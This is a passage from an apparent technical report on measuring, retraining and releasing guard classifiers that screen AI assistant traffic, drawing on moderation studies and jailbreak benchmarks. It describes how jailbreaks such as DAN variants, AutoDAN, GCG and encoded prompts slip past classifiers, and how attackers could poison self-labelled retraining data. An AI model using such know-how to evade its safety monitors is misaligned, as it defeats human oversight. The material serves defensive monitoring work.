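Items with a low chance of selection should have a second reviewer. In the example, one harmless request mislabelled as harmful in the lower stratum would add 124 nonexistent misses. Reviewers also need to see the surrounding conversation to recognise escalating attacks.

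### How social networks estimate what they missed

Social networks have measured missed content this way for years. Facebook's preferred measure is prevalence, the estimated share of content views that are of violating content. Facebook (2019) compared it to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air. The company has also reported how much of the hate speech it removed was found by its own systems before a user reported it. That share rose from 23.6% in its early reports to over 97% by 2021, but Facebook (2021) acknowledged that it did not show what the company was missing.

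Meta estimates the prevalence of violations from labelled samples of views. For some violations, it samples more heavily where they are more likely to occur. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts adult nudity and sexual activity at 0.07% to 0.08% of Facebook views in the second quarter of 2026. For the rarest violations, reviewers find too few examples to estimate a rate, so Meta gives only an upper limit. An operator screening for biological weapons would often have to do the same.

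YouTube's equivalent is the violative view rate. Google commissioned and paid for an assessment of it, *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, by Barnett (2021), a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. YouTube sorts views into four strata by a classifier's score, with a fifth for videos that have no score. In Barnett's worked example, reviewers label 4,000 views a day, and 0.2% of all views are of videos that violate the rules. The lowest-risk stratum has 80% of the views and gets 52% of the labels, while the highest-risk stratum has 1% and gets 6%.

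The standard deviation of the daily estimate in this example is 0.054 percentage points, compared with 0.071 for a simple random sample. A daily estimate would still typically be off by about a quarter of its value. Averaging the daily estimates over three months reduces the margin of error to about 0.01 points. YouTube's published rates ranged from 0.17% to 0.20% between early 2020 and early 2021, and Google (2022) reported 0.10% to 0.11% for the third quarter of 2022.

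The stratum for videos without scores would be useful for a guard classifier too, because some requests exceed the classifier's length limit and some agent actions skip it. An operator who samples only by score would miss these. YouTube divides each day's labels among the strata according to violation rates over the previous 90 days. Barnett suggests considering 30 days instead, because a long average may be a poor guide when rates change quickly, and this advice also applies to guard classifiers.

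The precedent is weaker for assistants. A violating video may reach millions of people, so platforms weight their estimates by views, whereas an assistant's answer usually reaches one person and its severity matters more than the number of views. Meta also excludes private conversations on Messenger and Instagram from its measurement, and an assistant's traffic is mostly private conversations.

### OpenAI's early moderation classifier

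*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) is the foundational paper on training a guard classifier on live traffic. It describes the classifier behind OpenAI's moderation service, which scored text for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, and for three severe subcategories. Only 0.04% of sampled user prompts included self-harm and 0.017% included hateful threats, so random sampling alone would have produced very few examples of either to train on.

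The researchers used active learning, in which the current classifier is used to help choose which items people label next. They first drew a large random sample of production data, masked personal information and scored every item. They then selected some items at random, some from those scoring above a threshold in any category, and some from those scoring closest to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.

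Finally, they rebalanced the selection using metadata, giving each group a weight proportional to the square root of its size. They do not say which metadata they used. If they grouped items by customer, a customer with 10,000 items would get ten times as many places as one with 100, instead of a hundred times as many.

To test the method, the researchers trained two classifiers, one with active learning and one with random sampling, starting from the same 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, they scored 500,000 production items, selected about 2,000 for labelling and added them to the training data. The table shows how often each kind of content appeared in the two selections.

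| Category | Random sampling | Active learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 21 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 12 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 21 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10 |
| Threatening hate | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17 |
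| None of these | 96.57% | 59.54% | |

Active learning improved the classifier more than random sampling did in every category. The ratios for the rarest categories are rough, however. If the random column covers only the items from the three rounds, its 0.03% for threatening hate represents about two examples. The two purposes need separate samples, because an operator who used the active-learning column to measure traffic would overestimate the frequency of self-harm content about twentyfold.

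A second experiment compared sources of training data using the area under the precision-recall curve, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a classifier finds more harmful items with fewer false flags. A classifier trained on about 90,000 public examples scored 0.06 for self-harm on production data. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised this to 0.09, and adding 60,000 labelled production examples raised it to 0.62. For hate, the three scores were 0.42, 0.55 and 0.84. The comparison is a little unfair to the synthetic data, much of which was designed to correct biases in detecting hate. But the large gain from adding production examples is good evidence that public data was a poor substitute for traffic. Production texts were usually much longer than the public ones and often contained worked examples for the model to imitate.

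### Starting without labelled traffic

Synthetic data was more useful before OpenAI had any labelled examples (a "cold start"). The researchers filled in templates with random details and gave them to GPT-3. One template asked for a forum post about a friend's self-harm that included the word "camera" but not "self-harm". The resulting texts were enough to train both a first classifier and the people who would label real traffic. For categories that stayed rare after several rounds, the researchers gave the model real examples to imitate and sent its output for labelling.

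They also tried adding twice as much synthetic text as they had labelled data, with each label taken from the prompt that produced the text. This made the classifier worse. An operator adding a new policy category can therefore reasonably start with synthetic data, but should check the labels and rely on synthetic data less as it collects real examples.

Unlabelled traffic helped at this stage too. The researchers trained the classifier to represent public and production texts in similar ways. This raised the self-harm score from 0.06 to 0.28 when only public labels were used, but the gain was only 0.01 when labelled production data was also used for training. The method could suit a service that is allowed to store its traffic but not to show it to reviewers.

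### Checking human labels

Overall agreement between reviewers is a poor measure of quality when harmful items are rare. In the example with 200 harmful requests in a million, a reviewer who marked everything safe would agree with a perfect reviewer 99.98% of the time.

Markov and colleagues dealt with this by auditing each category separately. An auditor relabelled ten items that annotators had marked as undesired and ten that the classifier had scored above 50%. The first ten reveal harmless items labelled as harmful, and the second ten reveal harmful items that annotators overlooked. But a harmful item appears in neither group if annotators labelled it safe and the classifier gave it a low score. To find such items, a team also has to audit some low-scoring items labelled safe.

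The researchers also checked their existing labels for errors. They split the training data in half, trained a classifier on each half and used each classifier to score the half it hadn't seen. They flagged items where the prediction disagreed with the label, then audited a random portion of them. If more than 30% of the audited items had wrong labels, annotators relabelled all the flagged items.

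Some disagreements come from an unclear policy rather than careless work. Markov and colleagues held regular sessions to discuss edge cases and then rewrote their instructions. Reviewers' personal backgrounds also lead to disagreement. Markov and colleagues cite a 2016 study of hate speech in which the researchers, amateurs and expert annotators agreed only 14% of the time. Meta may have two people review a sample and a third settle any disagreement. This reduces random mistakes, but a majority vote can also override the only reviewer who recognises a slur or a local threat. Keeping every reviewer's label alongside the final decision is safer, because the team can later find the kinds of item on which reviewers disagreed.

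### Language models as labellers

A language model can label far more items than people can. Dobi and colleagues give a multimodal model the policy text and each sampled post, and ask it for a label and a short reason. They report that this cut the cost per label by about 95% and made daily measurement possible. On posts already labelled by policy specialists, the model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers', and its F1 score within about 0.5%. After launch, people still check a random subsample each day.

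A small false-positive rate can ruin an estimate of something rare. Suppose a judge, meaning a language model used as a labeller, catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless ones. Among 80,000 passed requests that include 16 harmful ones, it would mark about 94 as harmful, of which only 14 would be right. The measured rate would be nearly six times the true one. Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction:

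$$\theta = \frac{\theta_{\text{measured}} - f}{r - f}$$

where r is the share of harmful items the judge catches and f is its false-positive rate. The correction works only if f is known very precisely. In this example, an operator who believed f to be 0.08% instead of 0.1% would get a corrected rate twice the true one. Estimating f with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points would itself require about 100,000 human labels on harmless items.

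Having people read all 94 marked requests is much easier, since an expert can do it in an afternoon. This removes the false positives but does not find the two harmful requests that the judge missed.

Those misses are more serious if the judge and the guard classifier tend to fail on the same requests. Two models built on the same base model, or trained on similar data, may both miss harmful requests that are disguised in the same way. Suppose the judge catches 90% of harmful items in its validation set but only 40% of those that the guard classifier missed. If the guard missed 200 requests, the judge would find 80. Dividing by 0.9 to correct for the judge's own misses would give an estimate of 89, less than half the true number. A judge's average agreement with people is therefore a poor measure of how well it finds the guard's misses.

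An operator can directly measure how often the judge repeats the guard classifier's misses by giving it confirmed misses from bug bounties, incident reports and earlier human reviews, mixed in with ordinary traffic. A judge from another developer may miss different requests. Giving the judge information the guard lacked, such as the rest of the conversation, also helps. Humans must still label some requests that both models considered safe. If the guard is also the judge, its labels only repeat its own mistakes, which makes them risky for retraining.

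Labelling models can also change, so Dobi and colleagues fix the model version when they can and regularly retest it on newly labelled posts. They found that in many policy areas, day-to-day changes in prevalence came less from sampling error than from labelling problems and changes in the mix of topics, which labelling more posts would not fix.

### When the labels change

Measured rates can rise because reviewers apply the policy differently. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports that the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributes the apparent increase to better training and review procedures for the people who label samples. In *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), it gave the same main explanation for several increases. An operator who retrained a classifier in response to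 such an increase would be trying to fix a problem that may have existed all along.

A new rule has a similar effect. YouTube tightened its policy on online gambling in early 2025, and according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, this slightly raised the violative view rate. For a guard classifier, a rule change makes some old labels wrong in the measurement record and the training data. Reviewers rarely need to relabel everything. They can start with items on the subjects the new rule covers, plus a random sample of other items to catch unexpected effects.

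When the labelling policy changes, reviewers should label one random sample under both the old and new versions to keep the measurements comparable. If they mark 0.02% of requests as harmful under the old policy and 0.03% under the new one, the operator knows how much of the next month's increase comes from the policy change. Dobi and colleagues record the version of the policy, prompt and model used for each label, and periodically relabel older posts for comparison.

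### What reviewers have to read

To measure a rare harm by hand, reviewers must read many private conversations. In the uniform sample of 80,000, they would read about 79,984 harmless requests, including medical questions, business plans and accounts of family quarrels, to find 16 harmful ones. Stratified sampling reduces the number they must read, and language-model judges can reduce it further if people read only the items the judges mark and a random check sample.

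Masking names and addresses, as in OpenAI's 2022 system, protects users but can remove evidence a reviewer needs. A request for a named woman's home address may look like an ordinary question about finding a business once a program has masked her name. An operator who screens for stalking could let a few authorised reviewers see the original text.

Labelling harmful items carries risks. Markov and colleagues say that their annotators were vetted by counsellors, knew the risks before agreeing to the work, could stop at any time and had access to mental health support. Chemical and biological material adds a security risk, because the answer to a successful jailbreak may contain instructions that the reviewer could misuse or leak. Only a small group of trusted experts should read such answers in full. Other reviewers can often judge the request alone, although they cannot then tell whether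 the answer would have helped the user.

### Clio and errors by subject

Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to look for classifier errors without reading individual conversations. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. The system groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. The system then discards groups with too few accounts, and another model removes any description that still contains private information. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

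Tamkin and colleagues checked the safety classifiers Anthropic used at the time by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate a random sample of conversations from 1 to 5 for concerning behaviour. For each group of conversations, they compared the average rating with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71. They then examined the groups where the two measures differed most.

The groups that the classifiers flagged too often included requests for help with CVs, programming questions related to security, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons creatures. The researchers suggest that CVs caused false positives because they contain a lot of personal information, as do attempts to track people. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of conversations in a group about writing an "uncensored" novel with extreme sexual and violent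 content, and 31% in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

Some of the unflagged conversations may have been acceptable, so these percentages are not miss rates. The researchers treated Claude's ratings as correct, so the comparison cannot reveal harms that both Claude and the classifiers missed. The comparison is most useful for deciding where to label next. For example, a developer could draw a few hundred CV conversations for human review and use the confirmed false positives in training.

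Clio also found abuse that no single conversation revealed. In one group of conversations, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No conversation broke the rules on its own, but investigators concluded that the accounts were coordinated, then removed them.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for rare behaviour, such as one case of extreme misuse. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off two of its privacy protections, the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results to accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how someone could extract private information from Clio's summaries, so an operator should restrict access to the summaries too.

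### Thirty days of data, or none

An operator can sample only the traffic it is allowed to keep. At first, Anthropic's 30-day retention requirement for Claude Fable 5 covered even business customers with zero data retention agreements, under which Anthropic normally did not store their data. Anthropic explained that some misuse can be detected only across many requests. As of late November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* applied the same default to Fable 5.1 and 5.2 and to the Mythos models of the same generation. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless a safety investigation or the law requires keeping it.

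*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had relaxed its data retention requirement after businesses objected and OpenAI adopted zero retention. Under Anthropic's November terms, eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models with zero retention for internal business applications. Anthropic intends to move them to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, an automated monitoring system that lets customers keep the retained data in cloud storage they control. It planned to introduce this system in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check all traffic.

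A 30-day retention limit leaves little time for investigation. An operator who learned of the 2023 Discord jailbreak only when it reached a public website, more than three months later, could have searched only the last month of its use. When a policy changes, reviewers would need to relabel the comparison sample under the new rule before the text is deleted. If the operator's terms permit, it can keep the labels, scores and sampling probabilities after deletion. This preserves past error rates, but nobody can check them against the text.

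Requests from customers with zero retention cannot be sampled. Suppose these customers send 20% of requests, and reviewers find that 0.02% of passed requests in the other 80% are harmful. The overall rate is also 0.02% if the rate among these customers is the same, but 0.036% if their rate is 0.1%, and sampling more of the visible traffic would not reveal the difference. The two groups probably differ, since customers with zero retention are mostly businesses with sensitive data. Clio excluded some of the same customers.

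The operator can count flags and record scores for traffic it does not retain, if its agreements allow that. A judge could also label a random sample in memory and store only the totals, although nobody could check its mistakes later. Customers who keep their own data could label a sample under the operator's policy and send back the counts. Without labels from either source, the operator should report the error rate for retained traffic only and state the share of requests it could not sample.

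## How often to retrain and how to release an update

When a guard classifier starts to miss more harmful requests or flag more harmless ones, its operator can move a threshold, add a rule, rewrite the policy, retrain the classifier or replace its base model, listed roughly from quickest to slowest. The quick repairs limit the damage from a problem the operator already understands, while the slow ones can teach the classifier to recognise something new.

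### Thresholds and rules

An operator can change a threshold in minutes, without training data. But if the classifier gives a new jailbreak the same score as a harmless request for a recipe, any threshold low enough to block the jailbreak will also block the recipe request.

A rule targets a known attack. It may be a text pattern, like those Peng and colleagues generated from single examples, or a stored attack that the system compares with each new request. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Membrane* that guards with stored attacks tend to refuse harmless requests that resemble those attacks. Their system therefore stores the conditions for blocking an attack and those for allowing a similar harmless request. It needed no retraining and had the highest F1 of the guards they compared on all six jailbreak methods they tried.

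*LiSA* (2026) argues for this kind of repair when failures are rare and the operator learns of them from occasional user reports, which are too few to retrain on. However, users mostly report wrong refusals, so relying on their reports alone would mainly make the classifier more lenient.

Rules also accumulate. If 50 rules each wrongly match 0.01% of harmless requests, and the matches don't overlap, together they block 0.5% of harmless requests, ten times the share of all queries that Anthropic's production classifier refused. An operator should delete a rule once a retrained classifier catches the attack without it.

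### Policies that a classifier reads at run time

Most classifiers learn the policy from labelled examples, not from its written text, so a new policy requires new labels and retraining. Even with Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, a developer who edits the constitution has to generate new examples and retrain.

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that take a policy and a text and return a verdict with their reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an internal counterpart called Safety Reasoner, whose policies the company can change faster than it could retrain a classifier. OpenAI often launches a new model with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. Starting strict makes sense because most early errors are then wrong refusals, which users notice, rather than violations that go undetected.

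This flexibility takes a lot of computing. In some launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute. To save time and money, OpenAI has smaller classifiers choose which content needs checking, and sometimes runs the check in the background while the user reads the answer. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can be more accurate than safety reasoning.

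Accuracy falls when a model has to apply several policies at once. In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model judged 46.3% of test items correctly under every policy it received, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner and 32.5% for the general-purpose model from which OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard. One wrong verdict made the whole item count as wrong, so accuracy on individual policies was higher. If each item came with five policies and errors were independent, 46.3% would correspond to about 86% on each policy. Even so, an operator who puts a dozen policies into one prompt should expect more mistakes than a test of any single policy would show.

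Newer results are mixed. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested ten frontier language models and five guards with configurable policies, and found them far from reliable when one rule depended on another or the policy defined a new concept. Real policies do both. For example, an exception for medical staff may apply only to certain drugs. *AdaGuard* (2026) addresses this by training on examples where the policy changes and the interaction stays the same, or the reverse. Its policies contain one to 100 rules.

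Other researchers have made such guards faster. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) replaced written reasoning with ten internal steps, which made its guard about 11 times as fast as a reasoning model of similar size, with an average accuracy of 84.5%. *Jev-Guard* (2026) arranges policies in a tree, selects the relevant one and then classifies the item, which takes 240 milliseconds on average. It chose the correct branch 93.1% of the time, so about one item in 14 may have been judged under the wrong policy.

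Rewriting a policy is the natural fix for concept shift, where the right label has changed. It helps less against jailbreaks. An operator can write that a ban covers encoded requests, but the classifier still has to recognise what the encoded text means.

### Retraining on the classifier's own labels

*JailbreaksOverTime* is the most direct test of how often a jailbreak classifier needs retraining. Its dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. The researchers trained a classifier with three billion parameters on the first month and tested it on the rest. Without retraining, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months.

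The researchers then tried retraining a classifier on its own labels (self-labelling). Each week, the latest version labelled the new prompts. The researchers added these prompts to all the earlier data, treated the labels as correct and trained the next version. For comparison, they retrained another classifier each week with the true label for every prompt.

With the threshold set for a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the classifier detected 95.8% of jailbreaks without retraining and 99.7% when retrained weekly on its own labels. Retraining on true labels also gave 99.7%, but self-labelling needed no human labels after the first month.

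The likely reason is that most of these jailbreaks changed gradually. If the current version labels a slightly altered DAN prompt correctly, the next version can learn from the alteration, and the following variant will differ only slightly from prompts it has already learned. If a variant differs too much, the classifier labels it harmless and the next version learns that mistake.

### What the results say about cadence

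When the researchers started with a full month of human labels, retraining monthly worked as well as retraining weekly. Both self-labelled versions detected 99.7% of jailbreaks in the final month of data at a 0.1% false-positive rate, compared with 94.5% for the version that was never retrained.

The retraining interval mattered more when training started with only one week of labels. This table gives the share of jailbreaks detected at two false-positive rates.

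| Retraining | True labels, 1% false positives | Self-labels, 1% false positives | True labels, 0.3% false positives | Self-labels, 0.3% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 99.8% | 97.5% | 99.8% | 97.3% |
| Monthly | 99.8% | 96.7% | 99.8% | 95.6% |
| Every two months | 99.7% | 96.3% | 99.6% | 95.5% |
| Never | 98.0% | 98.0% | 95.5% | 95.5% |

Waiting two months instead of a week to retrain lowered performance by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points with true labels and by 1.2 or 1.8 points with self-labels. At a 1% false-positive rate, retraining on self-labels at any interval did worse than not retraining.

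That last comparison is uncertain because the researchers ran each test only once. When they repeated their main experiment ten times, the result for the classifier without retraining had a margin of error of two percentage points, so a gap of half a point could easily be due to chance. The contrast between true labels and self-labels is better supported, because it appears at every retraining interval and at both false-positive rates. An operator with a limited budget would probably gain more from better labels than from retraining more often.

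Retraining on fewer self-labelled items did not work well either. Using only the half of the data the classifier was least certain about lowered detection from 99.8% to 97.8%, and using only the least certain tenth lowered it to 96.8%. Self-labels are presumably wrong most often on these items, so they are useful for retraining when human reviewers label them, as in OpenAI's active learning, but not when the classifier does.

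### Attacks the classifier has never seen

The researchers tested how their classifier handled an abrupt change by using two automated attacks absent from the data, AutoDAN and GCG. Both use a program to search for text that makes a model comply, and GCG's text is often gibberish. Among the prompts that produced harmful answers, the self-labelled classifier detected 10% of the AutoDAN attacks and 14% of the GCG attacks. If such attacks appeared in live traffic, self-labelling would add most of them to the training data as harmless.

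The researchers built a second system, called active monitoring, to find attacks of this kind. It works in three steps.

1. A moderation classifier checks the assistant's responses, and the system keeps only prompts whose responses look harmful.
2. A language model separates the reusable jailbreak from the particular harmful request.
3. The system combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests, each about a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small language model. If the responses contain at least five kinds of harm, it reports a jailbreak.

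The last step works because a universal jailbreak can draw out harmful answers on many subjects, while a prompt that merely mentions abuse does not. Active monitoring detected 51% of the successful AutoDAN attacks and 79% of the successful GCG attacks. It detected 95.9% of the ordinary jailbreaks in the dataset that produced harmful answers, a lower rate than the self-labelled classifier achieved.

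Active monitoring had a false-positive rate of 1%, or about 10,000 false alarms a day on a service with a million harmless requests a day. Reviewers could not read them all, but they could group the extracted jailbreaks by wording and start with those that many accounts use. This would leave out an attack that one person keeps private. Active monitoring also depends on a moderation classifier to recognise the harmful response, so it would probably miss answers in code or metaphor.

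### Why live traffic may be harder

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks in *JailbreaksOverTime* come from only 76 templates on a website where people voted for the prompts that worked. Nobody recorded how often people used each template, so the researchers simulated usage by drawing ten jailbreaks for each day, with some draws favouring prompts that had many votes and others favouring prompts whose votes were rising. They attached a different harmful request to each jailbreak. The real mix of jailbreaks may have changed faster or slower than the votes did.

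They also assumed that attackers did not know about the classifier or try to evade it. An attacker who finds a prompt that gets past the classifier could send many harmful requests with it, and each would enter the training data as a harmless example. Self-labelling would make the weakness harder to remove.

The harmless prompts came from WildChat, while most of the jailbreaks came from the voting website and from forums. A classifier could therefore learn to tell the sources apart, as the self-harm detector trained on two Reddit forums apparently did. This may partly explain why even a classifier trained on a single week of data detected 98% of jailbreaks.

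The share of jailbreaks in the data also affects what fraction of flagged prompts are harmful. Jailbreaks make up about one in six prompts in the dataset. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the classifier would correctly label roughly 3,890 of them as harmful and mislabel only 20 harmless prompts. Harmful requests are much rarer in the earlier example of a service on launch day. At the same false-positive rate, about half of the items flagged there are harmless, and the next version would train on them as harmful examples.

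Self-labelling is therefore safest as a supplement to human labelling. An operator could use it for items that closely resemble human-labelled examples. Reviewers could then check the flagged items and a sample of the passed ones before any enter the training data. The operator should not use self-labels after a policy change, because the old classifier would still apply the old rule.

### Updating without forgetting

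The researchers retrained on all the data collected so far, which keeps old attacks in the training set but takes more computation each month. Updating the classifier only on new examples takes less computation but risks forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities as it learns new ones.

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested this method with a toll-road company that runs a customer-service assistant. The classifier is a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters. It also measures how far each prompt's internal representation lies from those of ordinary safe and unsafe prompts, and treats distant prompts as possible new attacks.

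The researchers applied ten jailbreak methods to unsafe prompts and updated the classifier on the resulting prompts one at a time. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones. The classifier reached its best detection rate for a new attack after a median of two updates, compared with four for Llama Guard. Prompts encoded in Base64 or translated into Zulu took more updates.

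When the classifier was retested on 954 ordinary prompts to measure forgetting, its median F1 was 0.85 after an update with LoRA and 0.80 after an update to all the weights. But 640 of the prompts were unsafe, so a classifier that flagged every prompt would also score 0.80. After the full update, the classifier may have been flagging nearly everything, which would also explain why it detected 100% of every new attack.

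The updates contained only attacks, which makes false positives likely. A classifier updated on fifty unsafe examples and no safe ones can improve its score by flagging anything unusual. LoRA seems to have limited this, but Yang and colleagues do not report how many harmless prompts in unusual formats the updated classifier flagged.

On a live service, the system that looks for unusual prompts would also flag harmless ones. Its published precision and recall imply that it flagged about 33 of the 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. At a million ordinary requests a day, that rate would produce 35,000 false flags, and labelling them all as attacks would train the classifier to block ordinary users.

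In another test, the researchers updated one classifier on all ten attacks in turn and tested it on each attack immediately after the update for that attack. It detected every test prompt. The researchers conclude that the classifier remembered earlier attacks, but the result does not show this because they do not report retesting the first attack after the tenth update.

An operator can reduce forgetting by including old attacks, ordinary harmless prompts, and harmless prompts that resemble the new attack in the training data for every update. Peng and colleagues did part of this by mixing their generated attacks with an equal number of harmless prompts. After each update, the operator should retest every earlier attack and measure misses and false positives separately, since a classifier that flags everything can still have a good F1 score.

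### Replacing the base model

Sometimes the classifier keeps failing after retraining because its base model can't handle the text's language, encoding or length. A stronger base model may then help more than more training examples would.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, the main classifier detected 98.0% of jailbreaks without retraining, at a 1% false-positive rate, and a classifier about a third its size detected 93.5%. Weekly retraining raised the smaller classifier's detection rate to 99.7% with true labels, but only to 94.6% with labels it generated itself. A small model can therefore stay accurate as traffic changes if people label its training data, but it is a poor choice for labelling that data itself.

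A newer base model can also be cheaper to run. Cunningham and colleagues moved their larger classifier from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Claude Haiku 4.5 and reworked the software around it. Together, these changes cut the classifier's cost to about a third. Testers found high-risk attacks on the resulting two-stage system at nearly the same rate as on the earlier system.

The change takes longer because the new model's scores have a different distribution. The operator has to reset every threshold, rebuild the reference data for drift alarms and repeat the tests for each language and product.

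### How long an attack stays open

More frequent retraining shortens only part of the time during which a new attack works. If D is the average delay before the operator discovers the attack, R is the interval between retrainings and L is the time needed to train, test and release a new version, then

$$\text{average exposure} = D + \frac{R}{2} + L$$

The middle term is half the interval because discovery is equally likely to fall on any day between two scheduled retrainings. With a discovery delay of 10 days, weekly retraining and 2 days for release, the average exposure is 15.5 days.

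| | Discovery delay | Retraining interval | Release time | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly retraining | 10 days | 7 days | 2 days | 15.5 days |
| Daily retraining | 10 days | 1 day | 2 days | 12.5 days |
| Retraining every 30 days | 10 days | 30 days | 2 days | 27 days |
| Weekly retraining, discovery twice as fast | 5 days | 7 days | 2 days | 10.5 days |

Switching from weekly to daily retraining shortens the time an attack stays open by three days and requires seven times as many training runs. Halving the discovery delay shortens it by five days. The retraining interval hardly matters for an attack that stays private for longer. If the operator had learned of the 2023 Discord jailbreak only when it reached a public website after 109 days, the jailbreak would have stayed open for 114.5 days with weekly retraining and 111.5 days with daily retraining.

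The operator can also start retraining as soon as reviewers confirm a new attack, which removes the middle term and cuts the total in the first example to 12 days. A temporary rule does about as well. Suppose the operator adds a rule that blocks 80% of the attack one day after discovering it. The attack then works at its full rate for 11 days and at a fifth of that rate for the remaining 4.5, which is equivalent to 11.9 days at the full rate.

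The formula assumes that the first retraining stops the attack and that people use the attack equally often throughout. If the attack spreads, more harm occurs on later days than on earlier ones, so the harm from a slow release is greater than an estimate based on the average.

Frequent releases increase the risk of introducing a fault. If each release has a 2% chance of introducing a serious fault that the tests miss, an operator would average about one such fault a year with weekly releases and about seven with daily releases.

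To choose an interval, an operator can train a version of the classifier on data up to a past date and test it on each later week, using dated human labels. The fixed classifier in *JailbreaksOverTime* lost an average of about 0.6 percentage points of detection a month. At that rate, an operator who could accept a loss of one point would need to retrain roughly every seven weeks. Detection can also fall suddenly, so a confirmed new attack should trigger an extra run on top of the regular schedule, which is useful for gradual drift. A monthly schedule with emergency updates seems a reasonable starting point for many services, provided that humans check the labels.

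### Testing a new version before release

A regression test checks whether an update has broken something that worked before. A guard classifier's regression test should cover old attacks, attacks discovered after the training data was complete, ordinary harmless traffic, and harmless requests that resemble attacks.

A better average score can hide a serious loss, because the new version may still miss some attacks that the old one caught, as Anthropic's updated classifier for coding agents did. An operator should therefore list the items on which the two versions disagree and read the attacks that only the new one misses. If these attacks all use the same technique, attackers may be able to exploit it however good the average is.

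False positives also need separate limits for each group of users. Cunningham and colleagues set a probe and two larger classifiers to each refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the larger classifiers did. A chemist would notice the difference even though the overall refusal rate was the same.

Limits on false positives in each group have to allow for chance. Suppose a language has 5,000 harmless test items and the current false-positive rate is 0.1%, so the operator expects about five flags. If the limit is 11 flags, an unchanged classifier would exceed it about 0.6% of the time. With 20 such groups, the chance of at least one false warning per release is roughly 10%, and reviewers can check these warnings by hand. A classifier whose true false-positive rate had tripled would exceed the limit about 80% of the time. Smaller groups need either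 a looser limit or more test items.

Run-time policies need the same tests, because an edit to one rule can change verdicts under another. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for image classifiers, includes cases where changing the policy reverses the correct verdict on the same image. An operator can write similar pairs for text. If a new policy allows questions about a drug's dose but still forbids advice on hiding it in a drink, the tests should include both kinds of request under the old and new policies. One existing image guard scored 62.5 on one group of policies in the benchmark and 39.5 on another, so good results under the current policy are weak evidence of good results under the next one.

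Because software faults can create jailbreaks too, testers should attack the complete system, not just the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely only on synthetic tests can improve the classifier on those tests alone, and they recommend regular attacks by human testers.

Once a team has used a test set to choose settings, results on that set are no longer independent. Cunningham and colleagues combined pairs of classifiers and chose the weight for each pair on the same attacks they used to measure its success. Equal weights did almost as well for the pair made up of the probe and the larger classifier, so this probably made little difference there. A team that tunes dozens of settings this way could overestimate how well its classifiers work, and should keep one set of attacks unused until the final decision.

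### Shadow deployment

A test set gives only a rough idea of how often a new version will flag live traffic, as the earlier comparison with WildChat showed. Similarly, Cunningham and colleagues set the larger classifier in their two-stage system to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but the system refused only 0.036% of production traffic in its first week.

A shadow deployment avoids that problem by running the old and new versions on the same requests. Suppose each version flags 500 requests out of a million, but only 350 requests are flagged by both. The two flag rates would look identical on a dashboard. Reviewers need to read only the 300 requests on which the versions disagree.

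| | Flagged only by the old version | Flagged only by the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 30 | 60 |
| Harmless | 120 | 90 |
| Total | 150 | 150 |

In this example, the new version catches 30 more harmful requests and wrongly flags 30 fewer harmless ones. The 60 harmful requests that only the new version flagged are confirmed misses by the live classifier, so the team should investigate them at once. Harmful requests that both versions passed don't appear in the table, and finding them still requires a sample of passed traffic.

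A shadow deployment should cover every day of the week. Anthropic's ran for all of December 2025, which included a holiday period when fewer people than usual study or work. An operator whose traffic follows the school year should compare the results with those from other months before setting alarms.

A shadow deployment also can't show how users will react to the new version's blocks, or how a block will change every later action an agent takes. These effects appear only in a live release. During a shadow deployment, a user whose request the new version would have blocked still gets an answer, so they have no reason to reword the request or try another account. An agent likewise continues as if no block had occurred.

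### Staged rollout and rollback

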